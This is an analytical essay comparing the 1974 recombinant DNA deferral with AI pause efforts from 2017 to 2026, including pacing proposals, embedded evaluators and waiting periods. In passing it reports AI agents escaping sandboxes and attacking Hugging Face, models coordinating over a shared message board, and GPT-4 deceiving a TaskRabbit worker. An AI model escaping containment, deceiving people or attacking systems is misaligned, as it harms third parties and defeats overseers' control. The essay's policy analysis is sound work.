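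One reason the 2017 conference produced no pause is that its attendees had no particular experiment to object to. The 1974 letter on recombinant DNA described in two paragraphs the experiments its signatories wanted colleagues to put off. The AI researchers feared systems that did not yet exist. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and one of the organisers, told Gizmodo that "no current AI system is going to 'go rogue' and be dangerous". A pause would have required the attendees to decide which ordinary research led towards the danger, and they disagreed about how far off the danger was and whether it was real.

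That explains much of it, but some of the AI that worried people in 2017 already existed. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, reminded Conn that an automated trading system at Knight Capital had lost $440 million in 45 minutes, while AlphaGo, DeepMind's far more intelligent Go-playing program, had hurt nobody. Toby Walsh, who studies AI at the University of New South Wales, said that militaries were already in an arms race over AI weapons. Even on this concrete hazard, the participants agreed only to the general statement that an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons "should be avoided". They also lacked the power to do much more, because armies were building the weapons and a pause by university researchers would not have stopped them. Berg's committee, by contrast, had asked biologists to put off experiments that they controlled.

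The 90 per cent rule had a similar effect. Among 150 people, 16 objections were enough to block a principle, and according to Slate Star Codex the guests included many public sceptics of superintelligence. Weld, for example, endorsed capability caution because, as a scientist, he could hardly favour unjustified assumptions, but it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was imminent. He accepted the principle on risks with the same unease. Signatories with such doubts would probably have rejected a limit on research based on the claim that superhuman AI was imminent. This is an inference, since the institute's account of the drafting does not list the versions that failed or the support for each.

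A high threshold does not rule out restrictions, though. In 1975, four or five participants voted against the final statement, which included restrictions. If all of the roughly 150 participants voted, about 97 per cent accepted it, well above the 2017 threshold.

The biologists and the AI researchers faced different consequences if they failed to agree. Had the biologists broken up without a statement, the deferral would have stayed in place, at least on paper, and the lawyers had just warned them that others might write the rules. A scientist who wanted to return to the laboratory had a good reason to vote for safeguards he disliked. The AI researchers would have carried on as before without an agreement, so a restriction could only leave them worse off. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan 2024), a critique that also faults the conference for leaving out the public, highlights the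 order of events. In biology the moratorium came first and gave experts time to meet, while in AI the call for a pause came years after the principles.

Competition between companies worried people, but its effect is harder to assess. The Slate Star Codex author described the problem that political scientists and lawyers at the conference were working on: if two teams are equally close to superintelligence and the first to arrive gains a large advantage, both will probably skip the safety tests. He saw a need for regulation within countries and cooperation between them, and regretted that the attendees had few contacts among Chinese and Russian researchers. Musk said later in 2017 that companies "kind of have to race", because a competitor that raced while they held back would crush them. These remarks give good reason to think that a pause would have been difficult to keep. They don't show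 that competition prevented one in January 2017, because there is no sign that any company refused a request to pause.

### What became of the principles

The principles mainly influenced other documents. Blue and Hogan criticise the list but agree that it was among the first public sets of AI principles and shaped the agenda for later ones. In 2023 California legislators recited all 23 in a resolution, *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (California Legislature, 2023), and the Future of Life Institute cited them in the 2023 letter. The format was reused in April 2026, when more than 100 experts met at Asilomar to discuss AI in nuclear and biological security and the organisers adopted their own list, published as *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026).

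Meanwhile, the Future of Life Institute moved from principles to restrictions. Its 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe. The statement has drawn more than 106,000 signatures, about 18 times as many as the 2017 principles. But Futurism noticed that Altman, Amodei and Musk had not signed, nor had Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who now heads Microsoft AI. All four had attended the 2017 conference. The institute could ask for much more once it no longer needed nearly everyone at a conference to agree, but it lost the people best placed to comply.

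Company leaders have been more willing to sign nonbinding statements. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed the 2023 declaration that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*). Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, but he also founded xAI, which competes to build the most capable models.

The race that the 2017 signatories hoped to avoid therefore took place, and several of them led it. By 2026 many people inside the companies no longer believed that teams could solve the problem by cooperating among themselves. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies petitioned the US government, in "Pacing the Frontier", to back an international framework for slowing AI development. They acknowledge, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*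 (2026), that no laboratory is in a position to step back alone. Altman said that week that he had discussed the "need" to slow development with White House officials. The petitioners' position is close to what Musk said about racing in 2017, except that they want a government to change the incentives.

The petition also bears on the principle about self-improvement. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), it concerns the use of AI to automate AI development, and Amodei signed it. Since 2017, companies have put thresholds for automated AI research into their safety policies, but each company writes its own policy and can revise it. If the "strict safety and control measures" of 2017 had become a shared standard, the employees of these companies would have had less reason to ask for new tools nine years later.

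## The 2023 AI pause letter compared with the 1974 letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to immediately pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute's principles from its 2017 conference had not called for a stop to any defined kind of work.

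Future of Life Institute staff wrote the 2023 letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI organisations. The other signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign, according to its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Someone shared the letter on social media before the planned release, and hoaxers added false names to the list of signatories. When the news broke a week later, Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories. The institute's count had reached 31,810 by August 2026.

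| | 1974 letter | 2023 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Eleven molecular biologists | More than 31,000 people, few of them from the leading AI companies |
| Did they do the work in question? | Several did, including Cohen and Boyer, who were furthest ahead | Hardly any; no head of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic signed |
| What was to stop | Two types of experiment, defined by the DNA that went into them | Training AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4" |
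| For how long | No fixed period; a meeting early in 1975 would take stock | At least six months |
| What would end the stop | Better evaluation of the hazards, or adequate ways to prevent spread | No explicit test, only a general wish for confidence that the risks would be manageable |
| Who would check | Nobody | Nobody named, though the pause was to be "public and verifiable" |
| Whom the signatories addressed | Scientists throughout the world, and the director of the NIH | All AI laboratories, and governments if the laboratories did not act quickly |
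| What was to happen meanwhile | Experiments on the hazards, work on containment, guidelines, an international meeting | Shared safety protocols with outside auditors, and faster work on regulation |

### Who promised to stop

*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* committed its signatories to the same pause they asked of other biologists. The 2023 letter called on "all AI labs" to pause, which for most of its signatories meant asking other people to stop. The Future of Life Institute noted that only "a very small pool of actors" could train a model beyond GPT-4, and nobody who ran one of those companies signed. The signatories closest to that position were Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, known for its image generator, and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, a small London laboratory. Three research scientists at DeepMind also signed, but they could not commit their employer.

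The biologists also had some control over what their colleagues could do. TIME's *Doomsday* reports that scientists were writing to ask for plasmids, and that some of them planned the same tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up. "I was really shocked," he recalled. The danger he had in mind was therefore close, but the scientists who received these requests could refuse to send the plasmids. Nobody who signed the 2023 letter could have withheld chips or data from OpenAI.

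The 2023 letter quoted OpenAI's own statement that it might at some point be important for the most advanced efforts "to agree to limit the rate of growth of compute", and replied that the point had arrived. This was a shrewd choice, since OpenAI had already conceded the principle. But the company had left the timing to its own judgement, and the signatories had no power to overrule it.

### Plans for the interval

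The 2023 signatories asked for stricter enforcement than the biologists had. They wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, and a government moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Berg's committee had asked for neither. It relied on colleagues to comply voluntarily and, in practice, on support from funders.

The biologists were more specific about what would happen next. They gave three tasks to one official, the director of the NIH, who had money and staff, and set a time for the international meeting. The 2023 signatories assigned the safety protocols to "AI labs and independent experts", with no convener, meeting or deadline. Three weeks later, the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) filled some of the gap with seven recommendations for governments. These included making access to large amounts of compute conditional on a risk assessment and making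 developers of general-purpose AI strictly liable for the harm it caused. The institute addressed them to policymakers "regardless of whether the labs will heed our call", which suggests that it already doubted they would.

The institute chose odd precedents for a pause. In the letter, it claims that society "has hit pause on other technologies", and a note lists human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research and eugenics, but not recombinant DNA. The institute mentions recombinant DNA only in its answers to questions nine days later, where it uses the 1975 conference as its main example and loosely dates the halt in experiments to "the 60's and 70's". Of the cases in the note, the US government ordered the pause in gain-of-function research, and eugenics was a political programme that states abandoned, not research that its practitioners suspended. These two cases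 are better evidence that governments can stop things than that researchers will, so they support the letter's fallback, a government moratorium, more than its main request, a voluntary pause by AI labs.

### What followed

No leading developer announced a pause. Aguirre (2024) wrote a year later in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had, if anything, sped up. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, had organised the 2023 letter, but the dates of later announcements support his claim. Google presented its PaLM 2 model on 10 May 2023 and said it was already training a successor, Gemini. Anthropic released Claude 2 on 11 July, and Musk announced xAI the next day. On 18 July Meta released Llama 2, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download).

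Not all of this went against the letter. PaLM 2, Claude 2 and Llama 2 did not clearly surpass GPT-4, so their developers could have released all three during a pause. Gemini was the clearest breach. Google was training it during the six months and reported in December that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most of the standard tests Google had used. An early version of the letter had mentioned a GPT-5 in training, but Altman told an audience at MIT in April that OpenAI was not training one "and won't for some time". OpenAI may have come close to observing the six-month pause the signatories wanted, though for its own reasons and without promising to do so.

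Almost none of the signatories interviewed for *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) had signed with much hope of a six-month pause. They signed mainly to get the attention of developers, regulators and the public. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed although he "disagreed with almost every line". Struckman and Kupiec, two MIT students, emailed 143 early signatories, heard back from 37 and interviewed 21. The sample is small, and people with reservations may have been keener to explain themselves, but the organisers were not very hopeful either. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the letter to stop the companies, which he said were locked in a "race to the bottom".

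Berg and his colleagues meant their 1974 request literally, and even scientists who disliked it complied. The 2023 letter was very different, and to the extent that it worked, it worked as a petition. Peter Reiner, a neuroscientist who signed it, hoped it would give companies "some cover" for being cautious. He thought they had slowed down, but admitted that nobody could know how fast they would otherwise have gone.

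The pause letter did rather well as a petition. Six months later, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) concluded that the organisers had failed to secure a pause but had helped to make deep fears about AI respectable. The declaration on extinction risk followed on 30 May, with more than 350 signatories, including Altman and Hassabis, as Goudarzi (2023) reported for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Congress held hearings, the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI companies in July, and the British government called a summit on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, 28 countries signed a declaration promising to cooperate on safety.

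It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused. In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the Future of Life Institute takes credit for having "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk." But ChatGPT already had more than 100 million users by January 2023, and the EU had drafted its AI Act before the letter existed. Hearings like that summer's would probably have taken place anyway, though perhaps later and with less talk of catastrophe. In the same document, Gary Marcus, a psychologist who signed the letter, complained of "lots of photo opportunities" and no new laws.

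Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the letter had damaged its authors' credibility with developers by implying that no one else cared about humanity. Hoffman was hardly a neutral judge, since he had a competing model to build, but the organisers did need developers to cooperate. By September, Aguirre was speaking of "slowing down" AI and had shifted his hopes to the British summit.

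The Bletchley summit came about seven months after the 2023 letter, almost exactly the interval between the 1974 letter and the 1975 conference. But, as at the 2017 conference, no one had paused work pending the outcome, and a government or company that disliked a proposal could ignore it.

### "More powerful than GPT-4"

Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, complained that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Power in this sense is judged by what a finished model can do, and a company deciding whether to start a training run does not yet have that model.

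The institute proposed setting the limit by compute, the amount of calculation used in training. Developers know it in advance, it correlates with capability, and outsiders can in principle measure it because the most advanced chips come from a few suppliers. Compute is a good measure, but OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's, so only OpenAI knew where the limit was, and the companies expected to stay below it were its competitors. The institute's own policy brief had to rely on an outside estimate, which put GPT-4's compute at about eight times that of the next largest model and about 70 times that of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

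A compute threshold would have given the letter a measurable line, and others soon proposed some. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) drafted a ban on AI systems trained with more than 10^24 operations. Andrea Miotti worked at Conjecture, whose chief executive had signed the letter. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations, so GPT-4, at 70 times as much, would have taken about 2 × 10^25, or twenty times the proposed cap. The treaty would have required governments to outlaw GPT-4, including its use. It also provided for a yearly review, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. A measurable line was therefore possible in 2023, but anyone who drew one had to choose which existing models to ban and then keep revising the threshold. Two years later, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) was still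 comparing thresholds that might trigger a pause.

Mitchell's objection to the 2023 letter would mostly not have applied to the 1974 letter, because its signatories defined the experiments by their ingredients. A biologist about to join DNA from an animal virus to a plasmid knows it in advance, and does not have to predict how dangerous the result will be. The type 1 experiments were less clearly defined, since the exemption for combinations of antibiotic resistance that "already exist in nature" required someone to know what exists in nature. The signatories also asked scientists to weigh other experiments with animal DNA carefully, a request so vague that no colleague could have shown that someone had broken it. But they kept the vague wording for work they were willing to see continue, whereas in 2023 the whole request depended on a vague phrase. Berg's committee would have faced Mitchell's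 objection if it had asked for a halt to experiments "more hazardous than Cohen and Boyer's".

### Why six months?

People criticised the proposed six-month pause from both sides. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in TIME that he had not signed because the letter asked for too little, although he thought six months was better than nothing. He believed that the critical thresholds might not be obvious and that nobody could calculate in advance when a laboratory would cross one. Nate Soares, who ran the institute, did sign.

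*The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* objects that a line drawn at GPT-4 mainly restrained OpenAI and gave everyone else time to catch up, including companies whose people had signed the letter. The objection has some merit, since Stability AI published its first language models in April 2023, all far smaller than GPT-4 and so untouched by the pause its chief executive had endorsed. The institute replied to worries about rivals that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. But in the same set of answers, it admitted that the work to be done during the pause would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". These replies conflict, because a pause long enough for that work would also have given rivals time to catch up with OpenAI.

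The letter's "at least" six months leaves room for an extension, and the April policy brief describes a pause until laboratories have protocols that make their systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". No developer could meet that condition for its models today, so agreeing to such a pause would have meant stopping for years.

The biologists avoided the argument about length because they named no period, but their condition for ending the deferral was vague. Near the beginning of the letter they asked for a deferral until the hazards had been "better evaluated" or adequate containment methods existed. By the end it was enough that "attempts" had been made to evaluate the hazards and "some resolution" reached. They did not specify who would decide when that had happened. The vagueness was tolerable because the people who had asked for the deferral also organised the meeting that ended it,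 on a date they had announced in advance. A company that paused in 2023 could not have known when it would be free to resume, or whom to ask.

### The wrong harms

The 2023 letter supported its opening claim about "profound risks" with a list of publications, the first of which was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a critique of large language models. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell, who wrote the paper, criticized the letter. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" about imaginary digital minds overshadowed them. They argued that the harms were already present and came from people and companies deploying the systems. *Statement from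 the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, on the site of DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, asks regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

The institute replied that the two sets of concerns "are not mutually exclusive" and that it had backed legislation on present harms. The signatories were also a more mixed group than the critics assumed. Most of the signatories who answered Struckman and Kupiec did not expect an apocalypse but worried about misinformation, emotional attachment to chatbots, lost jobs and the concentration of power.

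But the reply does not answer the strongest part of the objection, which concerns the remedy. A pause in training would have addressed only fears about what larger models might become. It would have left every existing model on the market, as the institute stressed to reassure people. Stopping the next model does little about a chatbot already on sale that spreads falsehoods, or a company that underpays the workers who label its data. The 2023 letter asked whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda, but the pause it proposed would not have stopped people from using GPT-4 to do so.

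In 1974 the biologists asked for a deferral of the experiments that could cause the harm they feared. If nobody put tumour-virus DNA into *E. coli*, nobody could swallow *E. coli* that carried it. Critics later accused the biologists of ignoring the wider uses of genetic engineering. The deferral would not have affected those uses, and the biologists had not cited them to justify it. Its narrow scope lost them support among radicals but made their request easier to defend.

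### "What would you do with the extra time?"

Three years after the pause letter, Anthropic's chief executive proposed limits on the pace of AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), but he wrote that a pause had "made little sense" in 2023 because there was no good use for the time. He argued that the models of that period could not act coherently in the world as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. Slowing down to solve their alignment problems (the problems of making a model reliably pursue what its developers intend) would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026, by contrast, misbehave in ways that researchers can examine.

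As a claim about alignment research, this is plausible but somewhat exaggerated. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had deceived a worker on the freelance site TaskRabbit into solving a test meant to keep out bots, though this was in an experiment with human prompting. The institute cited the case at the time. Researchers therefore had something to study, but much less than they have now, and the letter's list of desirable qualities ("accurate, safe, interpretable" and so on) was not a research programme.

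Amodei's objection is weaker against the other measures the signatories wanted. The first step in his 2026 plan is to give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access to AI companies, an idea he takes from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside the staff. Setting that up did not require a dangerous model. His second step, coordination between companies, faces legal difficulties that he wants governments to help with, and lawyers could have started on those in 2023. He also counts time for public deliberation among the benefits of slowing down now, and it would have been a benefit in 2023 too.

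Amodei could answer that governments and lawyers can work while companies train models, as some did in 2023. A pause also halts model development in the meantime, which is most useful when the next model might be dangerous. If a field can pause only once, it should probably wait until then. This reasoning relies on recognising the moment when it comes, which Yudkowsky doubted anyone could do. Amodei thinks the moment has come because the warnings of 2026, especially the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, did little damage. People who accept his view of 2023 are assuming that the first clear warning will do little damage, and so far they have been right.

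The biologists of 1974 could have told Amodei how they would use a pause. The hazard was a bacterium they already had, so they could weaken it, measure its survival outside the laboratory and feed it to animals. These methods later became part of the NIH's system of biological containment. But the biologists did most of this work after February 1975. During the deferral they mainly organised a meeting, and even the design for a safer carrier dates from that meeting. The signatories of the 2023 letter could have used a six-month pause in much the same way if the companies had agreed to one.

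## The 2026 proposal by AI companies to slow their own work

No head of a leading AI company signed the 2023 letter, but in September 2026 several of them called for restraint in their own field. This made the situation in AI more like that of 1974, when Cohen and Boyer signed a request that applied to their own laboratories. However, the executives proposed pacing rather than a moratorium. Pacing slows the advance of AI capabilities while training and research continue, whereas a moratorium stops a defined kind of work for a period or until some condition is met.

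Compliance with a slowdown is harder to check than compliance with the 1974 deferral. A single forbidden experiment would have proved that a biologist had broken the deferral. Altman said that under pacing, progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). To catch a company breaking that promise, an outsider would need to know how fast the company could have progressed.

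### A resignation at Anthropic

In early September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years and accused the AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that his posts reached 100 million people. In *Scoop*, an interview for Axios, Mills (2026) reported that Coxon gave up his equity to leave. Coxon said in the interview that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

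Robert Pollack called Berg in 1971 about one experiment, and Berg could respond by postponing it. But Coxon was complaining about a race between companies, which no single laboratory could stop.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had already paused frontier training in August, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment in which the company tests models. By 11 September its chief scientist was saying that AI development needed to slow down, according to *'No one is prepared for the consequences'* (Cawley, 2026). Altman had also told a staff meeting that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary safety pause with its rivals. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, thought the rivals might be hard to persuade.

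### Amodei's two reasons

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He took the phrase from the petition that employees of AI companies had signed in July. That petition, as thezvi put it in the blog post *The Pacing of the Frontier*, had asked people to prepare for pacing in case it became necessary, but Amodei wanted to start pacing.

His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly, he wrote, because of recursive self-improvement, AI's growing ability to build its own successors. He feared that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. His second reason was the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He worried that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He added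 that milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if the attack had been its own.

The first reason has better evidence. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help as they would have without it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The botnet forecast is Amodei's personal judgement, which he presented as a worry, but his argument doesn't depend on its date. If the agents' capabilities are growing quickly and their loyalty is not keeping up, the next incident will probably be worse than the last.

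He hoped that slowing down would give researchers "even an extra year or two" to advance alignment before models reached critical levels of capability. He also thought that a coordinated slowdown would not cause the companies to lose any commercial advantage or the United States to lose any of its lead.

### The three steps

Amodei began by proposing embedded evaluators, teams from outside bodies such as METR that would have offices, access badges and laptops at each frontier company. They would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help judge whether its models were aligned, examining training methods as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this immediately and on its own, and Amodei called it the key to verifying any promise about pacing.

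The biologists had no such inspectors in 1974. Outside evaluators might notice what a company misses. For months, OpenAI trained models that had access to what was in effect a shared message board, and, according to thezvi, it discovered this only after the attack on Hugging Face. However, an evaluator invited by a company depends on that company's goodwill. Bank supervisors, Amodei's model for the role, do not depend on goodwill in the same way because they work for a regulator with legal powers.

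In the next step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Embedded evaluators could check whether each company kept to the limits. Amodei had foreseen legal difficulties, and within a week chatbot subscribers had filed an antitrust suit over the executives' statements. Altman welcomed a federal framework but said that companies need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety.

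The last step would bring in authoritarian governments, above all China's. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes the levels of agreement that Amodei thought possible, from the most feasible to the least:

- a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as producing biological weapons;
- tests of models before release, possibly through a global standards body;
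- a "speed limit" on models that can develop improved versions of themselves.

He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side its deterrent. He argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage and might make everyone much safer. The comparison is weakest on verification, which he acknowledged would be difficult. Inspectors can count missiles, but a government checking how quickly a foreign company's models were improving each other would need access to the company's computers. His ordering of the levels is therefore sensible, but the level that addresses his first reason for pacing is the hardest to reach.

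### Endorsements, a hoax and a question of motive

Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Microsoft's Satya Nadella all agreed within hours, according to Parekh's (2026) newsletter essay *AI*, but they did not all make the same commitments. Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would have them too. Four days after the essay, ABC News summarised the positions and named two companies that had committed to embedded evaluators, Anthropic and OpenAI.

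OpenAI had published its own policy a few days before Amodei's essay. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, promised to support international methods for deciding "when and how development should slow or stop" and asked for shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement. Altman accepted that safety work would have significant costs but said that pacing was worth them. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reports that he wanted to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly. He also warned against leaving powerful AI in the hands of a few entities, according to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

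Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which supplies much of the industry's chips, opposed a coordinated slowdown. On 14 September President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. His dismissal was a practical problem for Amodei because two of the three steps needed Washington's help. The later White House accord on superintelligence encouraged steps similar to embedded evaluators, but it did not create a law.

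Other critics thought the companies were offering too little. The word "pinkie" in Siddiqui's headline reflects the complaint that a voluntary promise means very little from a company under commercial pressure. People who want a ban, such as the signatories of the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence, can object to the goal itself, since pacing leads to the same systems somewhat later. Amodei's answer is that the later systems will be safer if alignment research catches up in the extra time. That depends on the research succeeding, and Anthropic's own head of alignment science had just said that there was no plan yet.

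In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, had just finished two profitable quarters, and was reportedly telling investors about a market worth $30 trillion. Even if Amodei's concern was genuine, Karpf argued, the industry should not be the one to police itself.

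In 2023 critics had accused the people asking for a pause of the opposite motive, wanting time to catch up with OpenAI. Any slowdown will benefit somebody, so the suspicion cannot settle whether this one is a good idea. The details of a limit are better evidence of whom it favours. A limit that slows every company by the same proportion keeps the leader in place, while one that applies only to models that advance the frontier falls on the leader first and gives followers time to catch up. Anthropic has adopted the second kind for itself. But companies also gain influence over the rules by proposing them, and Karpf's objection covers that too.

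### The November sequel

On 30 November Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build the technology first and that its benefits are great, and he believes that people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

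The essay explains why he expects other companies to copy one company's restraint. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the employers they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and he says those employers become much more interested in a practice after a few such conversations. He calls this a race to the top. It works best for a company in the lead, and he admits that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field. OpenAI's quick promise to accept embedded evaluators fits his theory, but OpenAI was under pressure over the Hugging Face attack and had other reasons to make it.

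Amodei then set out five principles for a federal law, which Parekh summarises. They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they start to train a frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test and audit models, with the power to block releases and internal training.
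3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies.
4. Companies would wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days.
5. Capability thresholds would block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security had not improved to match.

Amodei rejects a general pause, but under the second and fifth principles he would impose particular pauses by law. A company that crossed a capability threshold without adequate safeguards would have to stop work on that model until it had them, which is close to how the 1975 conference treated the riskiest experiments. An auditor who could block training would have more power than the NIH had over private companies in the 1970s.

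An evaluator can check a waiting period by counting days, without knowing how fast the company would otherwise have gone. If each model helps to build its successor and cannot start until the wait is over, a 14-day wait, which Anthropic has adopted for itself, would allow at most 26 generations a year, and a wait of 60 to 90 days only four to six. At present the shorter wait slows a company little. If METR is right that AI nearly doubles the pace, a company that lost all AI help for 14 days would fall about a week behind, and Anthropic gives up only the help of its newest model. The wait would matter much more if generations began to follow each other within weeks, which is the danger it is meant to address.

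During the 14 days, Anthropic's staff may use the new model for safety and security work, but not for research aimed at making future models more capable. This rule is open to dispute because some research serves both purposes. A technique that makes training more reliable, for example, can make a model both safer and more capable. Evaluators working inside the company will have to judge such cases. They have begun work. Anthropic agreed in October to an assessment by METR, and Amodei reported in November that the company was working with embedded evaluators.

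On the day Amodei's sequel was published, Altman and OpenAI president Greg Brockman proposed a different sort of limit in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that it was imperative to continue building smarter AI, but that people should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to them. Pacing restricts how fast companies develop AI but doesn't cap its eventual capability, so a company could respect either limit and break the other.

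### What the companies did from September to December

The companies kept releasing models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 is dated September, and the company announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Meta introduced Muse Wonder on 12 October. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, when it stopped new sign-ups for its $200 ChatGPT subscription because of heavy use of the model. The testing firm Artificial Analysis was ranking Google's Gemini 4 Carbon by late October and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

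Two companies nevertheless reported holding back some of their work. OpenAI paused training a second time in late September, after its agents again escaped a sandbox that it had strengthened since the Hugging Face attack, according to Kahn (2026), *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. It resumed in October, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Amodei set out Anthropic's measures in a November essay, and Constantin (2026) describes them in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

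| Company and date | What it stopped or delayed | What ends the restraint |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Frontier training | OpenAI strengthened its security, though not enough |
| OpenAI, late September to October | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and internal use of its most advanced models | Tighter security, and no internet access during frontier training |
| Anthropic, November to January at least | Pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which it learns from large amounts of data | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress on safety and security |
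| Anthropic, announced 30 November | General release of new frontier models | Better classifiers, the programs that detect misuse |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Use of a new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days after training |

Anthropic said that no incident had prompted its delay. It said that it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, had moved dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month gap, so the delay would set Anthropic back against its rivals unless they also slowed down.

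A sceptic can accept all this and still find the delays short. Amodei wanted an extra year or two for alignment research, but it would take nearly nine six-week delays to add one year. His waiting period is a quarter of the shortest one he recommends to Congress, and he describes the voluntary steps as experiments, which a company can end when it likes. Anthropic announced its pause on general releases three weeks after releasing Fable 5.2. On 29 November, Google DeepMind, whose chief had endorsed pacing in September, credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. Amodei asked Congress to slow that process the next day.

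Amodei would reply that unilateral steps have to be small. A company that stopped for a year by itself would lose its influence over the others, and the most careless company would set the pace, which is why he wants a law. This is a reasonable defence of 14 days as a start, but a weaker defence of the idea that company leaders can restrain their field themselves, because on this reasoning most of the slowing must come from government.

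### Measured against 1974

The 1974 letter defined the experiments to be deferred by the genetic material they used. Under Amodei's September definition of pacing, companies take "adequate time" to align and safeguard their models, but people can disagree about what is adequate. His November rules are more exact, but Anthropic's wait applies to a model that "advances the frontier", a phrase as open to dispute as 2023's "more powerful than GPT-4". One improvement on 2023 is that Anthropic applies the test after training, so it can measure capabilities that it would once have had to predict.

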